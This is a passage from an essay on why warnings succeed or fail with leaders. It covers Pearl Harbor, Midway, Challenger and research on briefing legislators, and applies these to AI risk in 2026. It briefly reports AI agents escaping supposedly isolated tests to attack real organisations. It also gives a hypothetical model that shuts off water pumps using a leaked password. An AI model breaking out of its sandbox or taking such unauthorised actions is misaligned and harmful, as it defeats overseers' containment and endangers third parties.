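Some of a leader's other concerns belong in the calculation. If the utilities were going to use the same model to find flaws in their own software, holding it back would delay the repairs. Adding £15 million for that delay raises the threshold to 17.5 percent. An engineer who doesn't know about the repairs may think the minister reckless even if the two agree about the risk to the pumps.

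### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

These calculations start with a leader who has only one warning to consider. American officials in 1941 had many clues to sort through, as Roberta Wohlstetter described in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it noise. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack on 7 December 1941 but couldn't pick them out of the noise.

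In the autumn of 1941, for example, American codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so it could have wanted the information for ordinary naval intelligence, though in hindsight the message seems an obvious sign of an air raid.

On 27 November Washington sent its commanders in Hawaii an explicit warning of war. The Navy's version listed the Philippines, the coast of Thailand and Malaya, and Borneo as likely targets. The Army's commander, General Walter Short, prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them easily. He told Washington that he had taken measures against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him. Short had acted on the warning, but he had prepared for the wrong danger, and the parked aircraft made an easy target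 from the air.

### Why Midway went differently

Six months later the same navy surprised the Japanese at Midway, an atoll northwest of Hawaii. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025), Commander Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor could read only a small part of the Japanese naval code. They still worked out that a large operation was coming and that its target, which the Japanese called "AF", was Midway. To check the target, the Americans had the garrison at Midway report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water.

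Naval codebreakers in Washington disagreed with Rochefort's team, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had to choose between them. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) quotes an argument for preparing. If no attack came, the Navy might "look silly", but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the Japanese struck and the Navy wasn't ready, it would suffer another Pearl Harbor, this time with no excuse. This argument applies the action rule and also counts the blame, and after Pearl Harbor both favored preparing. Nimitz recalled ships from the South Pacific and had his carriers waiting. Japan lost four carriers in the battle, and the United States lost one.

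In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl concludes from this comparison and others that preventing an attack takes both a specific tactical warning and receptive leaders. A tactical warning gives the place, time or method of an attack, while a strategic one indicates that an enemy is hostile and may act. E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*, drawing on Dahl, classes most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor as strategic and several as specific.

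Two reviewers in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describe Dahl's explanation of Pearl Harbor differently. According to Herman Reinhold, Dahl blames both a lack of tactical intelligence and the commanders' poor response. Jamie Sculerati writes that, in Dahl's account, the information was available before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, and the main difference was that Nimitz was receptive. Comparing the two battles can't show how much each factor mattered, because both the intelligence and the commanders' response to it changed. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) instead stresses the influence of individuals, including the man who convinced Nimitz to trust his analysis.

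Reinhold also objects that Dahl doesn't explain what American leaders could have done about the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia even if they had believed it was coming. In the action rule, e was close to zero. A leader may accept a warning completely and rightly do nothing if no available measure would help.

By Dahl's standard, "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" is a strategic warning, while "this model shut off the pumps in 9 of 30 simulated runs, in 4 of them using a password left in a file" is much closer to a tactical one. A minister who receives the second warning can at least ask utilities to remove the passwords. But Dahl's advice is subject to the paradox Proctor described, because experts who wait for details leave leaders less time to act on them.

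Recipients also differ in how specific a warning they need. Sculerati suggests that military commanders are used to deciding under uncertainty and may accept ambiguous information from a source they trust, while law enforcement officials often set such information aside because they have to build a case for court. A regulator who expects an AI developer to sue may behave more like law enforcement.

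### Betts on why reform has limits

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster decay. He doubted that any reorganisation could solve the problem. He attributed major failures mainly to leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

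Betts thought the usual remedies were either impractical, because leaders have so little time, or likely to create new problems. If analysts always present the worst case, leaders will either spend money on dangers that never come or stop listening. A leader can have rival experts argue in front of her, but he observed that someone without expertise has difficulty choosing between them.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can make a later warning less persuasive. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than they did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. When Egypt and Syria were about to attack in October, he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues. This explanation for his failure is one scholar's judgement, which the historian Michael Handel gave Betts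 in a personal communication. The May alarm may not have been false, since an attacker who sees the target preparing can call off the attack.

Betts also repeats a story about a retired official who had worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. He said, "I was only wrong twice." Two errors in 47 years is an accuracy of 96 percent, but those errors were the world wars, so anyone who relied on him would have been unprepared for both.

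Betts and Dahl are compatible. If failures are inevitable in the long run, specific warnings and receptive leaders can still make them rarer.

### Nobody's job

A warning can also fail when everyone believes it. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling lists among the causes of surprise contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". He adds that people tend not to act until they are sure they must, which is usually too late.

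The former officer in The Cipher Brief argues more generally that no office has the authority to turn a warning into preventive action. An intelligence producer's job ends with the warning, a policymaker's begins with a decision, and an implementer's begins with carrying it out, so nobody is responsible for the step between warning and decision. His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American agencies predicted it correctly, but governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and greatly increased lethal aid only after Russian troops had crossed the border. By contrast, the company whose intelligence team he led moved people out of the region in time.

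The contrast is weaker than he suggests. Moving employees is cheap and almost certain to protect them, while sanctioning Russia early was expensive and might not have stopped the invasion. American officials also argued at the time that sanctions could deter Russia only while they remained a threat. So governments may have made a decision he disagrees with, rather than left the decision to nobody.

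He proposes naming a person, by title, who is responsible for turning warnings into action and whom superiors judge on the results. He also recommends rehearsals and asks senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning that didn't come true. For the water pumps, a government could decide in advance that one official must answer every such finding within ten days, either by ordering a precaution or writing down why not. The second option is important because if her superiors count only the precautions she takes, she will take too many.

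### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against the launch the night before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of the people involved, so we can follow the warning almost hour by hour.

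Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage to a seal in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Commission found that NASA had also minimised the joint problems in management briefings.

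On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold makes rubber stiffer, so the rubber rings that sealed the rocket's joints might move too slowly to close the gap as it fired. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest flight so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past two seals and left the grease "jet black".

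In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised its concerns with NASA. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. The evidence was thin. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without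 it. He said the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present agreed to recommend launching, and one of them faxed NASA a signed statement.

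Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice the change until days afterwards. Nobody could have met the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the day of the accident, so any proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

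Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the seal was a matter for his own level, which had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and the matter was settled. Lucas didn't pass this on because he was outside the launch reporting line. Aldrich; Gene Thomas, the launch director; the director of the Kennedy Space Center; and Jesse Moore, who headed the launch chain from headquarters, all told the Commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about them.

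Putting a named person in charge would not have been enough here, because people were already in charge and nobody told them about the warning. The managers below them may not have been hiding anything, since they had a signed recommendation to launch from the company that built the rocket. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers have a right to hear an engineer's input and then decide.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

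Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* found that engineers and managers at NASA estimated the risk very differently. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other, and those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, were far more confident than those at Marshall.

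| Who made the estimate | Event | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Working engineers | Loss of shuttle and crew | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA management | Loss of shuttle and crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Independent consultant | Failure from the main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Marshall engineers | Failure from the main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Rocketdyne engineers | Failure from the main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
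| NASA management | Failure from the main engines | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew would cost $3 billion. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 100 per flight, a precaution that would prevent it is worth up to $30 million per flight. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the precaution is worth at most $30,000, so a manager who believed those odds would reject almost any delay.

NASA managers took the shuttle's 24 earlier flights as evidence of safety. But even if the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 flights in a row without one was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. Someone who started out giving equal weight to that estimate and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44 percent probability after those flights. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from the first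 shot in Russian roulette.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that a risk analysis done after the accident estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100. A later NASA study put it much higher, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a news report copied on the website collectSPACE. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. If the higher figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely. NASA may have been very lucky, or the analysts may have overestimated the early risk because they knew what later went wrong.

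### How Pentagon officials answered in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, warned on social media that people inside the industry think AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI systems that improve themselves. His post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, answered it at a defence conference.

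According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Michael said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said the post combined many fears, including fear of data centres and of change, in "one well-written tweet". He also said the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

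The first part of his answer explains why the warning spread and leaves open whether it was true. The second part is an argument about remedies. Markets give companies a reason to fix failures that their customers notice and suffer from. They do much less to protect people who never bought the product, such as the residents of a town whose water supply an AI agent shuts off. Michael was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which may have made him less receptive to one of its former employees, though Coxon had criticised the company too.

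Coxon's warning was hard to act on because it was strategic in Dahl's sense. Even an official who fully accepted it would have had to work out what to do. Michael was leading the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, so slowing down would have been a large and immediate setback for him.

On 23 September another senior Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, cited rivalry with China. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that he acknowledged that any new technology has risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He added that American companies were ahead and would stay ahead. President Trump had also argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

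Under the action rule, this argument depends on how much of the danger an American slowdown would remove and whether China would slow down too. Suppose that unrestrained development carries an expected loss of 50, in any unit, and that slowing down means losing 20 in delayed benefits and another 15 in ground lost to China. If an American slowdown removed the whole danger, it would be worthwhile, since 50 exceeds 35. If Chinese developers carried on and the slowdown removed only half the danger, it would not be worthwhile, since 25 is less than 35. If both countries slowed down, neither would lose ground to the other, and slowing down would prevent a loss of 50 at the expense of 20 in delayed benefits.

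None of the critics MeriTalk mentions was replying directly to Stanley, but some of their proposals avoid his objection. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development until safeguards exist, and he had also called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a 12 September essay that developers must improve their models more slowly, and he too had called for global cooperation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a slowdown.

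An agreed pause isn't unilateral, but it works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. If they can't, Stanley's objection still applies. His confidence in the American lead also weakens his argument somewhat, because a country that is well ahead loses less from a short delay, and its models account for more of the immediate danger.

### The case for scepticism

Officials hear many warnings, and most may be wrong even when the source is good. Suppose a source examines 1,000 possible dangers, of which 2 percent are real, and flags 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the others. It would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so only about 16 percent of its warnings would be right. That share depends heavily on how common real dangers are.

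| Share of dangers that are real | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A sceptical official can therefore expect to be right most of the time without examining any particular warning. But a warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. With the £20 million precaution and the £200 million loss, acting is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being right, and here the chance is 15 percent. Acting on all 116 warnings would cost £2.32 billion and prevent £3.6 billion in losses, even though 98 of the precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

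The official may have money for only 20 precautions, and after the first few dozen false alarms her colleagues may treat her the way Elazar's colleagues treated him. Checking a warning before acting on it helps with both problems. If a second source with the same error rates examines the danger independently and also flags it, the chance that the danger is real rises from 15 to 62 percent, but it stays at 15 percent if the second source only repeats the first.

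Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI. An official who thinks AI warnings are usually hype and an expert who thinks many are justified could agree on how reliable the tests are and still disagree about a particular warning. They would have to argue about how common real dangers are, and they can't learn that from famous disasters.

### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and asked them to judge from the facts alone how likely it had been. They rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

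Lucas told the Commission that he would have taken a different attitude to the launch if he had already heard that week's testimony. He probably would have, but that testimony was assembled around the one part that failed. *Power to Explore*, the official history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's conclusion as a failure to prevent a "predictable accident". The engineers did predict trouble, but a manager in January 1986 also had other parts to worry about, and investigators have no reason to collect the objections that engineers raised before flights that landed safely.

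When a harm doesn't occur, hindsight may instead lead people to think the warning was foolish, although a harm with a 10 percent chance of happening fails to happen nine times in ten. Fairer judgement would be possible if warners wrote down a probability and a date with each warning, and officials recorded their reasons when they declined to act.

### An unconfirmed AI warning and a confirmed one

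In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this concern. From June to August 2025, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group.

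These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the warning. It also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Officials who cite the trial as evidence that the 2026 models are safe go beyond the data, as do experts who assume that a new trial would show danger.

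Researchers had also warned for years that AI agents might escape their test environments. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a supposedly isolated cyber test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

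These incidents confirm that agents can leave a test and attack real systems. They don't confirm Coxon's much larger claim, though they are a reason to think it more plausible. They also don't show that the people who gave the warning are right about biology, where the evidence is separate. An official could reasonably pay for better isolation of tests immediately, since it costs little compared with another such attack, and ask for a trial with current models before deciding whether biology needs stricter rules than the safeguards developers already use.

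## Do briefings change what legislators and officials do?

Experts who think officials are too sceptical about AI often brief them to try to change their minds. A briefing can win an official's attention, change what she says she believes, lead her to take a public position, or change what her government does. These effects don't always go together. A minister could listen to an engineer explain the danger an AI model poses to water pumps, agree that it is real and say so in a speech, and the developer could still release the model on schedule. When someone reports that a briefing worked, it helps to ask which of these effects they measured.

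### Getting attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested which messages make legislators look into AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank, for comparison. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. All six invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

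*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. They conclude that stories were just as effective as expert information, but don't claim that they were better.

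Both figures are relative, so the number of offices behind them could be small. If each kind of message went to 2,400 offices and 5 percent responded to the plain description, that would be 120 offices, compared with about 154 for expert information and 161 for stories. More than 2,200 offices in each group would not have responded. A click also shows only that somebody in the office was curious, and that person may have disagreed with what the page said.

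Ethical messages did as well as economic ones, whatever the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, and so did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. They sent their emails a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators have heard far more about AI since then and may have firmer views, perhaps along party lines. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators to examine how AI policy might become partisan.

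Stories also seem to attract attention on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. However, the researchers wrote to legislators already known to be interested in the problem.

An expert who relies on a story risks being inaccurate. Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead police to jail an innocent person, but it doesn't show a legislator how often this happens. The engineer could open with the moment the simulated pumps stopped and then say that it happened in 9 of 30 runs. That would take only one more sentence, though Schiff and Schiff didn't test combining a story with a number.

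### Meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, one advocate held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with staff in the US Congress. He thought he had mostly got them to think more about the subject and make it a higher priority in their offices. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, which suggests that they wanted a proposal they could use as well as a warning. Someone who had tried similar work in Washington some years earlier was less hopeful, and warned that many congressional staff get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen.

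Some congressional offices lacked basic facts. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes another advocate, who in December 2024 met at least five offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. A meeting can easily fill such gaps. But both accounts come from people who wanted the meetings to have an effect, and neither can show what the offices would have done without the meetings.

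### Changing what officials believe

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, where elected mayors have considerable power over policy. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then told each official the location and sample size of a real study and offered to sell them its result. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average gave up tickets worth about $36.

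Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and they moved further when the study was large. Whether the study came from a rich country or a developing one made no difference. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results they already agreed with, though the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule this out. The experiment also measured beliefs only minutes after people saw the evidence.

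*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied less senior officials, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, who often brief ministers with no time to read research themselves. Most of the experiment took place at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part during breaks. Participants also included aid agency staff and researchers. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a development programme, then did so again after seeing new results. The researchers randomly varied the size of the reported effect and the width of its confidence interval.

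They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to combine old beliefs with new evidence. When both are roughly bell-shaped, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

where k = (variance of the old belief) / (variance of the old belief + variance of the result). The variance measures uncertainty, so a precise result gets a k near 1 and a vague one gets a k near 0.

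In the water pump case, suppose the minister thinks the model would succeed about 10 percent of the time, give or take 5 points (a variance of 25). Nine successes in 30 runs is a rate of 30 percent with a variance of about 70, so k is 0.26 and her estimate should rise to about 15 percent. Ninety successes in 300 runs is the same rate, but the variance is only 7, so k is 0.78 and her estimate should rise to about 26 percent. If she ignores the number of runs, she will reach the same estimate in both cases and react too much to the small test or too little to the large one.

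Vivalt and Coville's participants paid too little attention to confidence intervals and were too sure afterwards. Their implied 95 percent ranges were 31 percent narrower than Bayes' rule would have given. People responded more sensibly when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals. This is a reason for an engineer to write "9 of 30 runs" before "17 to 48 percent".

Participants also changed their views more when they learned that a programme worked better than they had expected than when it worked worse. If officials respond the same way to evidence about the safety of a profitable technology, they will give a reassuring test more weight than an alarming one. That is a guess, because someone running a development programme wants it to succeed, and a regulator may not feel the same about an AI model. Hjort and colleagues also looked for this asymmetry among mayors and found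 little evidence of it.

Officials started out more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than researchers, although they reported knowing less about them. But researchers were no less biased when they read new results. A scientist briefing a minister may therefore also be reading too much into a small study.

### Taking a public position

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment he ran in the legislature of a southern American state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. He then compared support for each bill among legislators he had briefed on it and legislators he hadn't. The briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor a bill, and colleagues who shared an office with them tended to follow. Co-sponsors support a bill publicly, unlike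 officials answering an anonymous survey, but most bills can gain co-sponsors without becoming law.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried to get British legislators to take a public position on AI. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Between September 2024 and February 2026, its adviser Leticia García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, of which 140 were first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of those, and only staff attended the other 14. By her breakdown, 42 percent of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35 percent were in the House of Lords, and 22 percent were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Commons members numbered about 59, or 9 percent of that House.

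ControlAI asked the lawmakers it briefed to support a short statement, and more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. García Martínez doesn't say how many of these supporters had received a briefing, so the share of the 126 people she briefed who agreed is unknown. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by then gave their support. At that rate, 140 briefings would have produced about 47 supporters. Either the later briefings were much more successful or many people signed for other reasons.

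García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and a growing number of voters used ControlAI's email tool to contact their MPs. She also credits events outside the campaign, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the briefings from these other influences. The people who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably also more open to the message than those who never replied.

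The statement is milder than the campaign's aim and doesn't mention a prohibition. It begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whether or not they are right. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Its signatories also ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so an MP who cares mostly about broken promises could honestly sign it. Still, the statement attracted signatures even though staff and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign one containing the word "extinction".

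Some parliamentarians went further than signing. In December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition, and in January 2026 members of the House of Lords repeatedly questioned ministers about superintelligence. Legislators can press ministers, but they don't run departments or order a company to hold back a model. García Martínez has also briefed the prime minister's office, but reports no decision that followed.

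Her practical advice is useful, though nobody has tested it. She found that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots, and that their small staffs had no time to learn more. She warns that parliamentarians are polite even when they disagree, so she looks for actions, such as an introduction or an offer to host an event, as signs of agreement. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up possible next steps much earlier. She also recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise.

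Some of her methods would worry a careful adviser. She opens with the list of famous signatories because, she says, a campaigner lacks the authority to make the case alone. The legislator then hears the signatories' conclusion without their evidence, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. There may be no good alternative in 45 minutes, but a legislator who signs because of the names will have little to say when another famous scientist disagrees with them.

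ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by copying part of Zelizer's method. It could randomly choose which half of the legislators who accept a meeting to brief first, then compare the two halves before briefing the second. Some legislators in the second half would already have heard the message from colleagues, as happened among Zelizer's office mates, so the comparison would understate the effect. It would still be a better measure than a count of signatures.

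The effect of closed meetings is even harder to judge. In September 2025 about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement that such systems could threaten security and stability. But the participants met under a rule against attributing remarks, and nobody recorded what they had thought beforehand. Geoffrey Hinton's closed-door briefing in September 2026 is hard to assess for the same reason. Privacy lets officials ask basic questions and admit doubts, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether anyone changed their mind.

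### What governments then do

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether a briefing changed policy. At a 2016 convention in Brasília, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials showing that the letters work and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipalities were sending such letters.

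Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, since mayors who choose a session on tax research may run keener administrations anyway. The random invitation offers a way around this:

effect of attending = (adoption among the invited − adoption among the uninvited) / share of the invited who attended

Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the chance of using the letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. Inviting 100 mayors would therefore bring about 38 to the session and lead about four more municipalities to send the letters.

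A session of less than an hour changed policy, but the change was easy to make because the letters are cheap and hardly anyone objects to them. A precaution against an AI model would usually cost more and anger a powerful company. The researchers also concede that the session may have worked by reminding mayors of the letters or by making tax collection seem more important, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well.

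*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) found a much smaller role for evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests how small changes in wording affect people's behaviour, had run 73 randomised trials with 30 American cities, mostly of letters and emails about matters such as unpaid bills. The cities had helped to design the trials and had cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked the city departments years later, they reported having adopted the new wording in 27 percent of cases.

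| Comparison | Adopted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the trial | Negative: 25% | Positive and statistically significant: 30% |
| Size of the effect | Smallest third: 17% | Largest third: 38% |
| City's contact person for the trial | Had left: 19% | Still there: 33% |
| Type of message | New: 12% | Already in use before the trial: 67% |

The gap between large and small effects could be due to chance, but the gap in the last row is too big for that. It was also far bigger than the 11 points that academics and the organisation's own staff had predicted. Cities that already sent a monthly letter only had to change its wording, but those that had started a new one had to find staff to keep sending it, and most stopped.

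DellaVigna and colleagues didn't assign cities to new or existing letters at random, so departments with existing letters could have been better run. But the gap was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city. It was also similar for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage doesn't explain it. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it either, since staff who said they remembered the results got them right in 14 of 15 cases. The researchers attribute the gap to organisational inertia.

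DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful changes. The employees most often wanted decision-makers to give the matter priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. This may partly reconcile the two studies, because the people in the Brazilian session were mayors, who could set priorities themselves. The researchers also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had persuaded municipalities more if they already sent taxpayers some communication, though they accept that another model could explain this.

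Experts with a warning about AI might therefore do well to look for an existing routine. In the water pump case, the government could add a check for passwords left in files to the security inspections that utilities already undergo. An official could do that by changing a form, and the check would continue after she moved to another job. But if no office has ever held back a model, someone would have to invent the procedure as well as make the decision. Even very good evidence might not bring that about unless a minister insisted.

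Routines also preserve mistakes. Cities adopted a quarter of the changes that seemed to make things worse in the trials, nearly the same share as of those that clearly worked. If officials put a useless precaution into a standard form, it may be hard to remove, even with later evidence against it.

### Exercises instead of briefings

In an exercise, officials have to act on a warning instead of just listening to one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens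 and updates each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Because a government team can take only two actions, it has to neglect something, as a real cabinet does.

The paper draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Government teams tended to make policy slowly and in reaction to events. Company teams often stressed safety when they talked to governments but gave it less priority in private. Players spied on each other constantly. They found it hard to reach agreements to slow down, and even harder to trust them. When one bloc was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

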